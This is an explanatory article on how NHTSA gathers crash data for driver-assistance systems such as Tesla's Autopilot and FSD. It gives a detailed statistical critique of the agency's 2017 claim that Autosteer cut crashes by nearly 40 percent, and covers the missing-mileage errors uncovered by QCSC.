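# Does NHTSA's reliance on manufacturers' crash data weaken its conclusions about driver-assistance features?

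## Where does NHTSA get its crash data, and what does it conclude from them?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the US federal agency that regulates motor vehicle safety, including driver-assistance features such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer a car and control its speed while a human driver watches the road. To judge such a feature, the agency may need to know how often cars crash while it is on, how far they travel with it on, and what a particular car was doing in the seconds before it hit something. Manufacturers hold much of that information, and are sometimes the only ones who have it, but they also stand to gain or lose from what the agency decides. How much this matters depends on which records NHTSA uses and what it concludes from them.

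### The agencies and the features they examine

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, under which NHTSA works, requires manufacturers to report safety defects to the agency and repair them free of charge. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), a guide for general readers, a company must report a defect within five working days of when it knew or should have known about it. The Act covers defects that create an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash, but sets no numerical threshold for "unreasonable".

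NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) has a little over 90 staff to investigate vehicle defects across the whole American fleet. In 2019 it received 75,267 complaints from the public, judged that 32,482 of them needed a closer look, and oversaw 966 recalls. Only 88 formal investigations were under way that year. NHTSA says this is because manufacturers often agree to a recall during informal talks.

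The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates selected crashes and makes recommendations, but it cannot order a recall.

The Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 system controls both steering and speed, but the driver must supervise throughout and be ready to steer, brake or accelerate at any moment. At Level 3 and above, the system is meant to do all the driving within set conditions. Tesla's Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-keeping feature called Autosteer, is a Level 2 system. Tesla's more capable product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is also Level 2 despite its name. Most manufacturers now sell Level 2 systems, and millions of cars have them. Because the driver and the software share control, crash investigators have to establish what each was doing.

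### How a defect investigation proceeds

ODI's staff screen incoming complaints and company reports every day. When they see a possible pattern, they place it on a grid of severity and frequency. Severity covers how badly the fault could hurt someone and whether the driver would get any warning. Frequency is the rate of incidents over a defined period. In the generic version of the grid, a fault that gives no warning and could kill reaches the red zone at the second of five frequency levels, while a fault that drivers can easily notice and that would cause only moderate injury reaches it at the fifth. A handful of incidents can therefore be enough to start an investigation.

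A formal investigation normally begins with a preliminary evaluation. The investigator sends the manufacturer an information request, a letter that legally requires it to answer questions and hand over records. If too many questions remain, ODI upgrades the case to an engineering analysis. Investigators may then send more requests, some to rival manufacturers for comparison, and run their own tests. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 months for an engineering analysis, but either can take far longer. ODI opened a preliminary evaluation of sudden braking in about 695,000 Teslas in February 2022 and closed it in June 2026.

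If the evidence suggests a safety defect and the company has not acted, NHTSA may convene a panel of its experts and then send a letter requesting a recall. Most cases never reach a formal ruling because the manufacturer files for a recall first, which NHTSA calls an "influenced recall". If the company refuses, the agency can formally decide that a defect exists and order a recall, and the Department of Justice can go to court to enforce it.

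NHTSA can also investigate whether a company met its legal duties. In a recall query, it examines whether the manufacturer notified owners properly and provided an adequate repair in reasonable time. In an audit query, it examines whether a company has met duties such as filing legally required reports. An audit query therefore concerns the data themselves, and it can matter a good deal where the agency has no other source.

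### Records that manufacturers do not control

Police officers write up more than six million crashes a year, and two national files start from their reports. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) is a census of crashes on public roads in which someone dies within 30 days. State employees code each case from existing state records, such as police reports, death certificates and registration files. NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System* lists no manufacturers' records among the sources. The Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) also covers crashes with injuries or only property damage, but it samples roughly 50,000 police reports a year from 60 areas that represent the country. Its coders add nothing to what the officer wrote, according to NHTSA's *Crash Report Sampling System*.

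No manufacturer can shape these files, but they contain little information about driver assistance. *Critical Areas in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Safety*, a university study of how dealers sell these systems and how police record them, found that most state crash forms have no field for driver assistance. In 2019, CRSS added a field for the highest level of automation engaged at the time of the crash, including a code for cars with a system that may or may not have been on. The latest manual, NHTSA's *Crash Report Sampling System Analytical User's Manual, 2016-2024* (2026), refers analysts to a special note on the removal of the automation fields. Police reports are incomplete even on familiar questions. In the 2024 data, whether the driver had been drinking is unknown or unreported for 34 percent of vehicles.

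Owners send complaints directly to ODI, more than 6,000 a month. Anyone may file one, and the agency publishes them with personal details removed. Complaints are useful for detecting a problem but are a poor measure of how often it occurs, because people complain more when it is in the news. In the sudden-braking case, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the investigation, notes that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage.

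ODI also reads lawsuits, news reports and insurance records, and it takes information from whistleblowers, whose identity the law protects.

NHTSA's own Special Crash Investigations teams can examine unusual crashes anywhere in the country, and they typically take on more than 100 cases a year. Since 2016, nearly 50 of their cases have involved Teslas in which investigators suspected that a driver-assistance system was in use, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). The agency also has a Vehicle Research and Test Center, and it buys cars from dealers to check them against federal safety standards. These tests depend less on manufacturers' honesty than NHTSA's other sources do. They show how a car behaves in situations that engineers thought to set up, but they reveal much less about how customers' cars perform on the road.

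Crash data also comes from the event data recorder, a device in the car that stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. The recorder stays with the wreck, so investigators who have the car and the right equipment may not have to rely on the manufacturer's account. The older federal standard called for five seconds of data before the crash at two readings a second, or about ten readings. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a new rule, raises this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or about 200. After petitions against the timetable, the agency announced in the Federal Register (2026) that manufacturers would have a four-year phase-in starting in September 2028. Even 20 seconds of speed and braking data will not show on its own whether a person or a computer was steering.

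### Records that manufacturers supply

Manufacturers send NHTSA early warning reports every quarter. These cover production numbers, claims that a defect killed or injured someone, consumer complaints, warranty and property-damage claims, and reports from dealers and field staff. Much of this arrives as totals with a code for the component at fault. NHTSA admits that the reports are weak on driver assistance. *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the agency's official case for continuing to collect crash reports, points out that early warning reports do not identify cars with Level 2 systems. Companies also don't have to include a fatal crash unless someone has already alleged a defect.

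NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 requires named companies to report certain serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA issued the Order under its broad power to make any person file reports or answer specific questions. It describes these reports as a primary source of information about possible defects in Level 2 systems. When it announced the Order, NHTSA said it might follow up any crash by sending a special investigation team or demanding more information from the company.

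Information requests get more detail because the investigator chooses the questions. In the sudden-braking case, ODI wrote to Tesla in May 2022 and July 2024, asking for production figures, field incidents, physical measurements of the braking events and Tesla's own assessment of the alleged defect. The closing document lists no incident reports from the early warning channels, 1,182 from ODI's own records and 25,731 from Tesla, about 22 times as many as ODI had.

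Many of the answers rely on telematics, the data that a vehicle sends to its manufacturer over a wireless connection. The manufacturer designs the system and keeps the data. Companies differ widely in how much their cars record and transmit. When the connection is good, a company may learn within minutes that an air bag has gone off but not know whether anyone was hurt. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that when the connection is poor, the company may never hear of the crash unless the owner contacts it.

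### Why the manufacturer may be the only one who knows

The physical evidence at a crash scene doesn't show whether a driver-assistance system was on. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving-assistance system was engaged. Within four days, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator, and that the car reached 73 mph. Both accounts may be true, since a system can be engaged until the driver overrides it. But the sheriff's office was relying on the driver's word, while Elluswamy could cite the pedal's position. NHTSA opened a special crash investigation, and its investigators need records from the car to check Tesla's version.

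Mileage data is even harder to get. A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, the amount of driving during which a crash could have happened. Odometers record a fleet's total miles, but not how many of them were driven with the system on.

Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and has 100 crashes, 20 of them with the system on. If drivers used the system for 10 million of those miles, it has 2 crashes per million miles, against 0.9 for driving without it. If they used it for 40 million miles, the rates are 0.5 and 1.3. The same crashes can make the feature look more than twice as dangerous as ordinary driving or less than half as dangerous, depending on how many miles were driven with it on. Outsiders can't count those miles without fitting instruments to customers' cars, and the Standing General Order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles travel.

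### Four kinds of conclusion

One conclusion NHTSA can draw from these data is that a feature changes the crash rate, as it did for Autosteer in 2017. This requires crash counts and mileage for driving with and without the feature, and the two kinds of driving have to be comparable. For instance, most Level 2 use may be on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. This kind of conclusion relies more heavily on the manufacturer's mileage data than any other.

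A feature can have a defect even if it prevents crashes overall. Lane-keeping software, for example, might save many drivers who drift but still fail dangerously in one recurring situation. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for incidents with a common fault and a common consequence, then decides whether the risk is unreasonable. It can often do that with a set of similar crashes and some engineering tests, without knowing how many miles were driven with the system on or off. Since most cases end in an influenced recall, the manufacturer usually makes the formal statement that a defect exists, in its recall report.

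ODI may also close an investigation without action when it does not find enough evidence of a safety defect. The sudden-braking case ended this way. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead of them. ODI identified no collisions, and reports fell from 45 incidents in 2024 to three in the first half of 2026. The office judged the demonstrated hazard to be low. Its closing document still includes NHTSA's standard statement that closing an investigation is not a finding that no safety defect exists, and that the agency reserves the right to act later.

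Finally, the NTSB and NHTSA's special crash teams usually investigate the causes of individual crashes, which does not require knowing how many miles other people drove. Investigators can inspect the wreck, measure the road and interview witnesses without the manufacturer's help. They may still have to ask the manufacturer whether the system was on, what its cameras detected and when it last warned the driver.

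## What was wrong with NHTSA's 2017 finding that Autosteer cut crashes by almost 40 percent?

In January 2017 NHTSA reported that crash rates in Teslas fell by almost 40 percent after the cars received Autosteer. That kind of comparison depends heavily on the manufacturer's mileage data. Two years later a small statistics company that had sued for the data found that NHTSA had counted tens of millions of miles as zero. Tesla's records were incomplete, but the gaps were easy to see in the spreadsheet, and NHTSA calculated the crash rates itself.

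### The Williston crash and investigation PE16-007

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran underneath a semi-trailer that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The driver, Joshua Brown, died at the scene. NHTSA sent a special crash investigation team. Data from the car showed that Brown had not braked or steered, and that the automatic emergency braking had neither warned him nor slowed the car. His last recorded action was to raise the cruise-control speed to 74 mph, less than two minutes before the crash. NHTSA reconstructed the crash and concluded that he should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds before impact.

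ODI opened a preliminary evaluation, PE16-007, on June 28. NHTSA initially estimated that the evaluation covered 25,000 cars, but by the end it covered 43,781.

In a July 8 letter, NHTSA (2016) asked Tesla for each car's total mileage and its mileage with Autosteer activated, and warned that an incomplete answer could cost the company up to $21,000 a day. NHTSA did not mention airbags in the letter or ask for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. It evidently revised its questions later, because some of the questions Tesla copied into its reply are worded differently, and one item in the reply concerns mileage at installation. The public version of Tesla's reply is mostly blacked out, so it is hard to reconstruct the exchange any further.

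NHTSA closed the case on January 19, 2017, without finding a defect. Most of its closing report is about engineering. The agency tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track. Both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. NHTSA also asked a dozen manufacturers about crossing traffic, and none described a braking system designed to handle it. Finally, it reviewed logs, which Tesla handed over under subpoena, from crashes that happened on Autopilot or within 15 seconds of leaving it.

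None of this work depended on the 40 percent figure or any other crash rate. NHTSA reasoned that the emergency braking was not designed for the situation in the crash, and that the driver should have been watching the road. One can dispute that reasoning, and the NTSB faulted Tesla's safeguards in its own investigation.

The figure appears in one short paragraph and a bar chart near the end of ODI's report. ODI used Tesla's mileage and airbag-deployment data for 2014 to 2016 Model S and 2016 Model X cars, all with the Autopilot package, to calculate the rate of airbag crashes before and after Autosteer was installed. According to a footnote, the rates cover all the miles the cars drove, whether or not Autopilot was on. So even if the arithmetic had been right, the comparison would have shown how crash rates changed after cars received the software, not how safely they drove while using it.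 NHTSA did not publish the number of crashes or miles.

### How the figure spread

Reporters and Tesla treated the paragraph as a finding about Autopilot. Fortune (2017) said the data supported Elon Musk's claims that Autopilot was preventing accidents and saving lives. Musk called the report "very positive" and highlighted the fall in the crash rate, according to Carrier Management (2017).

In March 2018 another driver, Walter Huang, died in California when his Model X hit a highway barrier with Autopilot engaged. Tesla responded that the US government had found its first version of Autopilot to reduce crash rates by as much as 40 percent. This claim was stronger than NHTSA's because it credited Autopilot with the reduction, while the agency had reported only that the crash rate fell after Autosteer was installed.

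There was already reason to doubt a fall that large. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, made a rough check in *Tesla's Fatal Crash* (2018) without access to the data. Smith assumed that drivers used Autopilot for half their miles, so a 40 percent fall over all miles would require an 80 percent fall on the Autopilot miles. But in Pennsylvania's records, about 20 percent of the vehicles in reported crashes had been struck from behind, which Autopilot could rarely prevent. It would therefore have had to prevent practically all other crashes. If drivers used Autopilot for only a third of their miles, and crashes were spread evenly over all miles, even a system that never crashed could lower the overall rate by only 33 percent.

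Smith thought other safety features might explain part of the drop. Tesla had added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warning about half a year before it released Autopilot, and they work whether or not Autopilot is on. All of the "after" miles therefore came from cars with these features, but not all of the "before" miles did. NHTSA's closing report cites research from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimating that automatic braking would cut rear-end crashes by 40 percent.

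NHTSA distanced itself from Tesla's interpretation of the figure on May 2, 2018. In a statement reported by Insurance Journal (2018), the agency called its analysis a "cursory comparison" that had not assessed how effective Autosteer was or whether it was on when the cars crashed. NHTSA had wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which could have been a reason to investigate further. It did not withdraw the figure, which nobody outside the agency and Tesla could yet check.

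### The lawsuit

Randy Whitfield, who runs a Maryland data-analysis company called Quality Control Systems Corp. (QCSC), had been seeking the data since February 24, 2017, when he filed a Freedom of Information Act request to find out whether anyone could replicate the result. As he complained in Safety Research & Strategies' *Quality Control Systems Corp. Sues DOT for Tesla Data* (2017), NHTSA had left out even the numerators and denominators of its crash rates.

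NHTSA wrote that it expected to answer by mid-April. When no answer came, QCSC sued the Department of Transportation on June 28. Three weeks later NHTSA refused the request. It cited the Act's exemptions for an agency's internal deliberations and for commercial information whose release would competitively harm the company that supplied it, in this case Tesla.

Judge Dabney Friedrich ruled in September 2018 that neither side had yet won, but she was plainly unconvinced by the arguments for secrecy. Tesla had argued that rivals could extract its secrets from the mileage data, and NHTSA had presented its method as part of its deliberations. Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* reports that Friedrich thought the investigator seemed to have done a "straightforward mathematical calculation", dividing airbag deployments by miles. The firm often works with Whitfield,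 and its account is partisan. NHTSA then withdrew the confidentiality it had granted Tesla and released the spreadsheet on November 27, 2018, 641 days after the request.

Someone requesting similar records today might have less success. In September 2025 Friedrich upheld NHTSA's refusal to release other Tesla records, according to the Department of Justice's summary, *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025). Tesla had shown that it kept the information private and that disclosure would harm it commercially. The Washington Post also sued for Tesla safety records, and a federal judge in the District of Columbia found that Tesla's software and hardware versions and its crash narratives were confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). Neither ruling concerned the mileage spreadsheet, so they do not settle whether a court would protect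 similar data now.

### How NHTSA counted the miles

Whitfield's company published its analysis in February 2019 as Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The spreadsheet contained 86 airbag deployments over 64.8 million miles before Autosteer, and 192 over 235.9 million miles after it. That is 1.33 deployments per million miles before and 0.81 after, a fall of 39 percent. So QCSC could reproduce NHTSA's number. (A second sheet in the same workbook has slightly different totals, with 84 and 189 deployments. QCSC could not explain the difference, which hardly changes the result.)

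Chance is unlikely to explain a fall this large. If crashes are independent random events, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 percent to one of about 52 percent. Had NHTSA published its crash counts in 2017, an outside statistician could have calculated this interval and been reassured. But the interval accounts only for chance variation in the number of crashes, not for errors in the mileage, which was where the problem lay.

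Dividing a car's miles into those driven before and after it received Autosteer requires its odometer reading when Autosteer was installed. According to QCSC, NHTSA asked for that reading. Tesla instead supplied the last reading before installation and the first reading after it. The two readings are identical for some cars, so the mileage at installation is known, but for others they are far apart and the mileage at installation is uncertain.

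Suppose a car's odometer read 2,000 miles at the last reading before Autosteer was installed, 9,000 at the first reading after, and 20,000 when Tesla last collected data. NHTSA's method counts 2,000 miles before Autosteer and 11,000 after. It leaves out the 7,000 miles in between, during which Autosteer was installed, but still counts any crash that happened in them. If the first of the three readings is missing, the method counts no "before" miles for the car.

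QCSC sorted the cars by which readings they had. The table gives airbag deployments and miles as NHTSA counted them.

| Readings for the car | Cars | Deployments before | Million miles before | Deployments after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mileage at installation known | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| No reading on either side of installation | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
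| Readings on both sides, with a gap | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| First reading after installation only | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Other combinations | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 |
| All cars | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

NHTSA seems to have assumed that the 14,791 cars with no mileage reading before or after Autosteer's installation already had it when Tesla sold them. That is reasonable for most of them, but the spreadsheet lists three "before" crashes among these cars, which is impossible if all of them had Autosteer from the start.

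The 14,260 cars with only a later reading are a much bigger problem. Fifteen of them had an airbag crash before Autosteer, so at least some of these cars were on the road without it. NHTSA added those 15 crashes to its "before" total but added no "before" miles for these cars. If they crashed before Autosteer at the same rate as the 5,714 cars with complete readings, 0.76 per million miles, they would have driven about 20 million miles in that period. Even at NHTSA's own "before" rate of 1.33, they would have driven about 11 million.

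NHTSA said in a footnote that about one-third of the cars had been driven before Autosteer was installed. QCSC counted 28,904 such cars, about two-thirds of the total, and found that NHTSA had included "before" miles for only half of them.

Removing the cars that have no "before" miles shrinks the fall in the airbag deployment rate from 39 percent to 11 percent, even without correcting for the gaps. The remaining 14,595 cars, which have mileage on both sides of installation, had 68 deployments over 64.7 million miles before it and 109 over 116.1 million miles after.

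### What the missing miles could hide

QCSC reports that the mileage gaps for the 8,881 cars total about 59 million miles, or 2.6 times the cars' recorded "before" mileage. Nobody can tell from the spreadsheet how many of those miles the cars drove before Autosteer. The bounds below show what each way of dividing the miles would imply. QCSC did not publish these bounds, but they follow from its figures.

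| Treatment of the 59 million miles | Rate before, per million miles | Rate after, per million miles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as NHTSA did | 1.59 | 0.71 | 55% fall |
| All before Autosteer | 0.44 | 0.71 | 61% rise |
| Half before, half after | 0.69 | 0.49 | 30% fall |
| All after Autosteer | 1.59 | 0.37 | 77% fall |

The 81 crashes could reflect a large rise in the crash rate or a larger fall, depending on how many of the missing miles were driven before Autosteer was installed. If about 71 percent were, the rates before and after installation are equal. A higher share means the rate rose after installation, and a lower share means it fell.

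Adding back the 5,714 cars with complete readings still leaves the result unclear. For all 14,595 cars with mileage both before and after Autosteer was installed, the change in crash rate could be anywhere from a 41 percent fall to a 71 percent rise. If the missing miles are split evenly between the two periods, the crash rate rises by about 4 percent, practically no change.

The true figure probably lies well inside these limits, since it is unlikely that all the cars received Autosteer at the very start of their gaps, or all at the very end. QCSC tried to narrow the range by looking at which cars had gaps. They were overwhelmingly cars with very few recorded "before" miles, and QCSC concluded that NHTSA had undercounted driving before Autosteer much more than driving after it. That is probably right in proportion, because the recorded "before" mileage was so small that even an equal split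 of the miles in the gaps would more than double it, while adding less than half to the "after" mileage. But the pattern does not show when in its gap each car received Autosteer, and without that the data cannot show even whether the crash rate rose or fell.

### How good was QCSC's own result?

The 5,714 cars with complete readings had 32 airbag deployments over 42.0 million miles before Autosteer and 64 over 52.8 million miles after. The rate rose 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. The evidence that Autosteer made Teslas more dangerous isn't good either.

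These cars are 13 percent of those NHTSA studied, but they supply 65 percent of the "before" miles in the whole spreadsheet. Nobody has explained why they have matching readings before and after installation when thousands of others don't. If they differ in how or where people drove them, their crash rates may not represent the rest. The numbers are also fairly small. The same kind of confidence interval that made NHTSA's result look solid runs from 4 to 143 percent for the rise in these cars' crash rate, so it only just excludes no change.

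QCSC also used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of an airbag crash changed after Autosteer, allowing for the miles each car drove before and after. The odds were 2.4 times as high after Autosteer, with a 95 percent interval from 1.57 to 3.8. But in the same model, driving more miles made a crash less likely, which makes no sense as a description of risk. QCSC pointed this out and suggested that the data might be too inaccurate for this analysis, or that a car in a repair shop after a crash stops adding miles.

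The odd mileage result also inflates the odds ratio of 2.4. Twice as many of these cars had a crash after Autosteer as before it, so the unadjusted odds ratio is about 2. The cars averaged about 9,200 miles in the later period and 7,400 in the earlier one, so adjusting for mileage should have lowered the ratio. The adjustment raised it because, in the model, extra miles were associated with lower odds of a crash. The simple 59 percent increase in crashes per mile is a better summary of these cars' record.

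Survivorship is a more serious objection. A car could only enter the before-and-after comparison if it lasted long enough to receive Autosteer. If a driver wrecked a car before then, the data include neither the car nor its crash, whereas a car wrecked after installation still counts. The spreadsheet is consistent with this objection, since 83 of the 86 cars with a "before" crash went on to drive more miles with Autosteer installed. Crashes that destroyed cars are therefore largely missing from the "before" side, which may explain some of the 59 percent rise.

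Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, should have lowered the crash rate after Autosteer was installed, because Tesla introduced it before Autosteer. It could account for some of the 39 percent drop NHTSA reported, but it cannot explain why crashes rose in the cars QCSC analyzed.

NHTSA could have avoided some of these problems by asking for different data. Tesla had also sold cars of the same models and years without the Autopilot package. QCSC called these a natural control group, because NHTSA could have used them to see how crash rates changed over the same period in cars that never received Autosteer. The spreadsheet does not include the mileage at which each airbag deployed. If Tesla knew that mileage, NHTSA could also have used survival analysis, which follows each car by mileage until it crashes or the record ends.

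The crash count may also have been incomplete, because the data included an airbag deployment only if Tesla knew about it. QCSC doubted that Tesla could have learned of nearly all of them, especially high-speed crashes in rural areas, where the car might fail to transmit. In 2018 Tesla announced a completely new stream of data for detecting crashes, which suggests that the older system was less complete. If Tesla missed the same share of crashes before and after Autosteer, the undercount would not bias the comparison. If it got better at detecting crashes as its software improved, the crash rate after Autosteer would look too high. QCSC said it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy.

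The company's case against NHTSA's 39 percent figure is much stronger than its case that crashes increased. It only had to show that mileage was missing to undermine the figure, and anyone can confirm that from the spreadsheet. It couldn't establish an increase because it had neither complete crash records nor two otherwise similar periods of driving to compare.

### The replies from Tesla and NHTSA

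Tesla objected that QCSC had "dismissed" all but 5,714 of the 43,781 cars. In a statement printed in Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit*, the company added that those cars represented about 0.5 percent of the miles Teslas had driven by 2019, and that its own recent figures showed fewer accidents with Autopilot in use. Whitfield answered, correctly, that his report had accounted for all 43,781 cars and that he had put all the data online. Tesla had a fair point about the small subset, but its statement did not address the missing mileage, and the miles that other Teslas drove after 2016 have no bearing on whether NHTSA added up the earlier ones correctly.

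NHTSA said it was reviewing the report "with interest" and would comment as appropriate. The investigator and the reviewer on PE16-007 had not responded to QCSC's invitations to discuss the findings before publication.

NHTSA's earlier defense, that it had only wanted a quick look at whether Autosteer cars crashed more, does not justify the calculation. A rough check can be good enough for that purpose if its errors tend to raise false alarms. But NHTSA counted 18 crashes in the "before" rate without any matching miles, which could only raise that rate and make a later increase harder to notice.

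In *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, Edward Niedermeyer (2019) asked whether NHTSA had been incompetent or had colluded with Tesla to present misleading data. Smith was milder in Claims Journal, describing an overworked agency whose "back of the envelope calculation" had taken on more significance than anyone intended.

The spreadsheet fits Smith's explanation better. Tesla had not supplied a latest odometer reading for 11 cars, and NHTSA subtracted the earlier reading from zero, which gave those cars negative mileage. This tiny error lowers the "after" mileage and so makes Autosteer look slightly worse, which someone trying to help Tesla would have had no reason to do. It looks as if someone copied a formula down a column without checking for blanks.

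NHTSA then withheld the data for 21 months from the one person who had asked to check them, which carelessness does not explain. During that time, Tesla continued to cite the 40 percent figure after a fatal crash. In later investigations of Autopilot, NHTSA did report a trend of avoidable crashes.

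## When does the source of the data matter, and when only the analysis?

If a university with no stake in Tesla had compiled the 2017 spreadsheet, with the same blanks in the mileage columns, NHTSA's method would have produced the same 39 percent fall, so Tesla's interest in the result isn't needed to explain the mistake. A company with a great deal to lose can also hand over complete and accurate records, and a careful analyst can draw a sound conclusion from them.

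A finding based on manufacturers' crash data can be unreliable because someone without a stake would have collected different records, or because the conclusion doesn't follow from the records. The second problem is easier to fix. If the records are public, an outsider can redo the analysis, as QCSC did. If the records are incomplete, more careful calculation can show how uncertain the conclusion is, but it cannot supply the missing crashes.

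### Where a conclusion can fail

Several parties handle information about a crash before it contributes to a conclusion about safety, and something can go wrong at each step.

| What goes wrong | Who controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not record the event | The manufacturer, within any rules NHTSA sets | A recorder that stores five seconds of data misses what the driver did ten seconds before the crash |
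| The record never reaches the manufacturer | The manufacturer's design, along with phone coverage and luck | The crash breaks the car's antenna |
| The manufacturer does not disclose the record, or does so late | The manufacturer | A crash report arrives months after the deadline |
| Someone defines the event badly | NHTSA in its orders, the manufacturer in its own statistics | A crash counts only if the system was on in the last five seconds |
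| Someone invents or alters a record | Whoever holds it, usually the manufacturer | A hypothetical log edited to show that the driver had taken over |
| Someone analyzes the records wrongly | NHTSA, when it does the calculation | The analyst treats missing mileage as zero |
| Someone claims more than the result supports | Anyone who cites it | Tesla credits Autopilot with a fall that NHTSA measured over all driving |

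NHTSA also has some influence over the manufacturer's steps through its rules for event data recorders and its information requests, though it can only demand records that exist.

Several of these failures can happen without dishonesty. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which describes its main investigation of Autopilot, a damaged antenna can stop a Tesla from reporting a crash. Even when the connection works, Tesla largely receives data only from crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt pretensioner. In NHTSA's national data for 2021, airbags deployed in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes.

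Late disclosure can also be innocent. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit query because Tesla had filed many crash reports several months or more after the crashes, when most were due within one or five days of the company learning of them. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Any analysis done in the meantime lacked those crashes whatever the reason for the delay, but the reason matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust Tesla's later reports.

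### What missing crashes do to a comparison

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a feature changed the crash rate and has the correct mileage for the periods before and after the cars received it. Some crashes are missing. The capture rate is the share of the crashes that happened which appear in the data, so each count equals the true number of crashes multiplied by the capture rate for that period. When the analyst divides each count by its miles, and then divides the "after" rate by the "before" rate, the result is:

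**Observed rate ratio = true rate ratio × (capture rate after ÷ capture rate before)**

A ratio of 1 means the crash rate did not change, and a ratio of 0.6 means it fell by 40 percent. If the data contain 60 percent of the crashes in both periods, the fraction in brackets equals 1. The analyst will underestimate the crash rate by 40 percent in each period but still get the change right. If the data contain 80 percent of the earlier crashes and 60 percent of the later ones, the fraction is 0.75, and a feature that has no effect on crashes will appear to prevent a quarter of them.

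The 2017 totals show how much missing crashes can matter. At NHTSA's earlier crash rate, setting aside the mileage errors, the cars would have had about 313 airbag crashes after Autosteer was installed. NHTSA counted 192. If Tesla knew of every "before" crash but missed 121 of the 313 "after" crashes, or 39 percent, the missing crashes would account for the whole apparent fall in the crash rate. The true change depends on what share of crashes Tesla knew of in each period.

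| Share of crashes captured before | Share captured after | True change in the crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 39% fall |
| 60% | 60% | 39% fall |
| 80% | 60% | 18% fall |
| 100% | 61% | No change |
| 60% | 80% | 54% fall |

Nobody outside Tesla knows which row is closest. Quality Control Systems Corp. complained that NHTSA never considered whether crashes were missing from its study. If Tesla's detection improved over time, the true fall was larger than the reported one, as in the last row. But drivers who use Autosteer on long rural highways may crash at higher speeds and farther from a cell tower, which would lower the capture rate after installation. It seems unlikely that this effect alone hid 121 crashes among cars with similar transmitters, but a smaller difference in capture rates is plausible and could still change the size of the result substantially.

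Tesla uses the equal-gaps argument in its current safety claims for FSD. It calls comparing Teslas on FSD with manually driven Teslas "the most direct and statistically valid comparison setup", because the cars belong to one fleet and use the same telemetry. Sharing equipment is an advantage, but it does not guarantee identical capture rates, since the chance of a report getting through depends on where the car is and how hard it hits something. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European approval of FSD, separates crash rates by road type but concedes that the company's fleet-wide studies cannot control for traffic density.

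The definition of an FSD crash can also bias the comparison. Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on at impact or had switched off within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. Suppose FSD steers toward a barrier, the driver takes over, and the car hits the barrier eight seconds later. Tesla would leave that crash out of the FSD count, which makes FSD look safer. If Tesla then counts it as manual driving, manual driving also looks more dangerous. The effect may be small, because in 43 of the 55 Autopilot crashes NHTSA examined in which the driver seemed to have switched off the steering by accident, the car crashed less than five seconds later.

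In comparisons with the rest of the country's cars, the vehicles don't even share the same equipment. Tesla claimed for much of 2025 that FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. A Reuters investigation, which Carrier Management republished in May 2026, found that Tesla had compared only its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with all crashes nationally in which a vehicle needed towing. Many crashes that need a tow truck are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, and the advantage shrank from about ten times to about three.

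Benedetti did not think FSD was really three times safer, partly because the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of all makes have better safety equipment. The tenfold figure could have come entirely from accurate records, and an honest, disinterested supplier who made the same comparison would have been just as wrong.

### Why a defect is easier to establish than safety

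Suppose ODI finds 20 crashes in which a system failed in the same way. If the manufacturer missed or hid others like them, the true number is higher, so 20 is the minimum. But missing reports could invalidate a finding that a feature is safe or that it reduced crashes, because that finding depends on there being few crashes.

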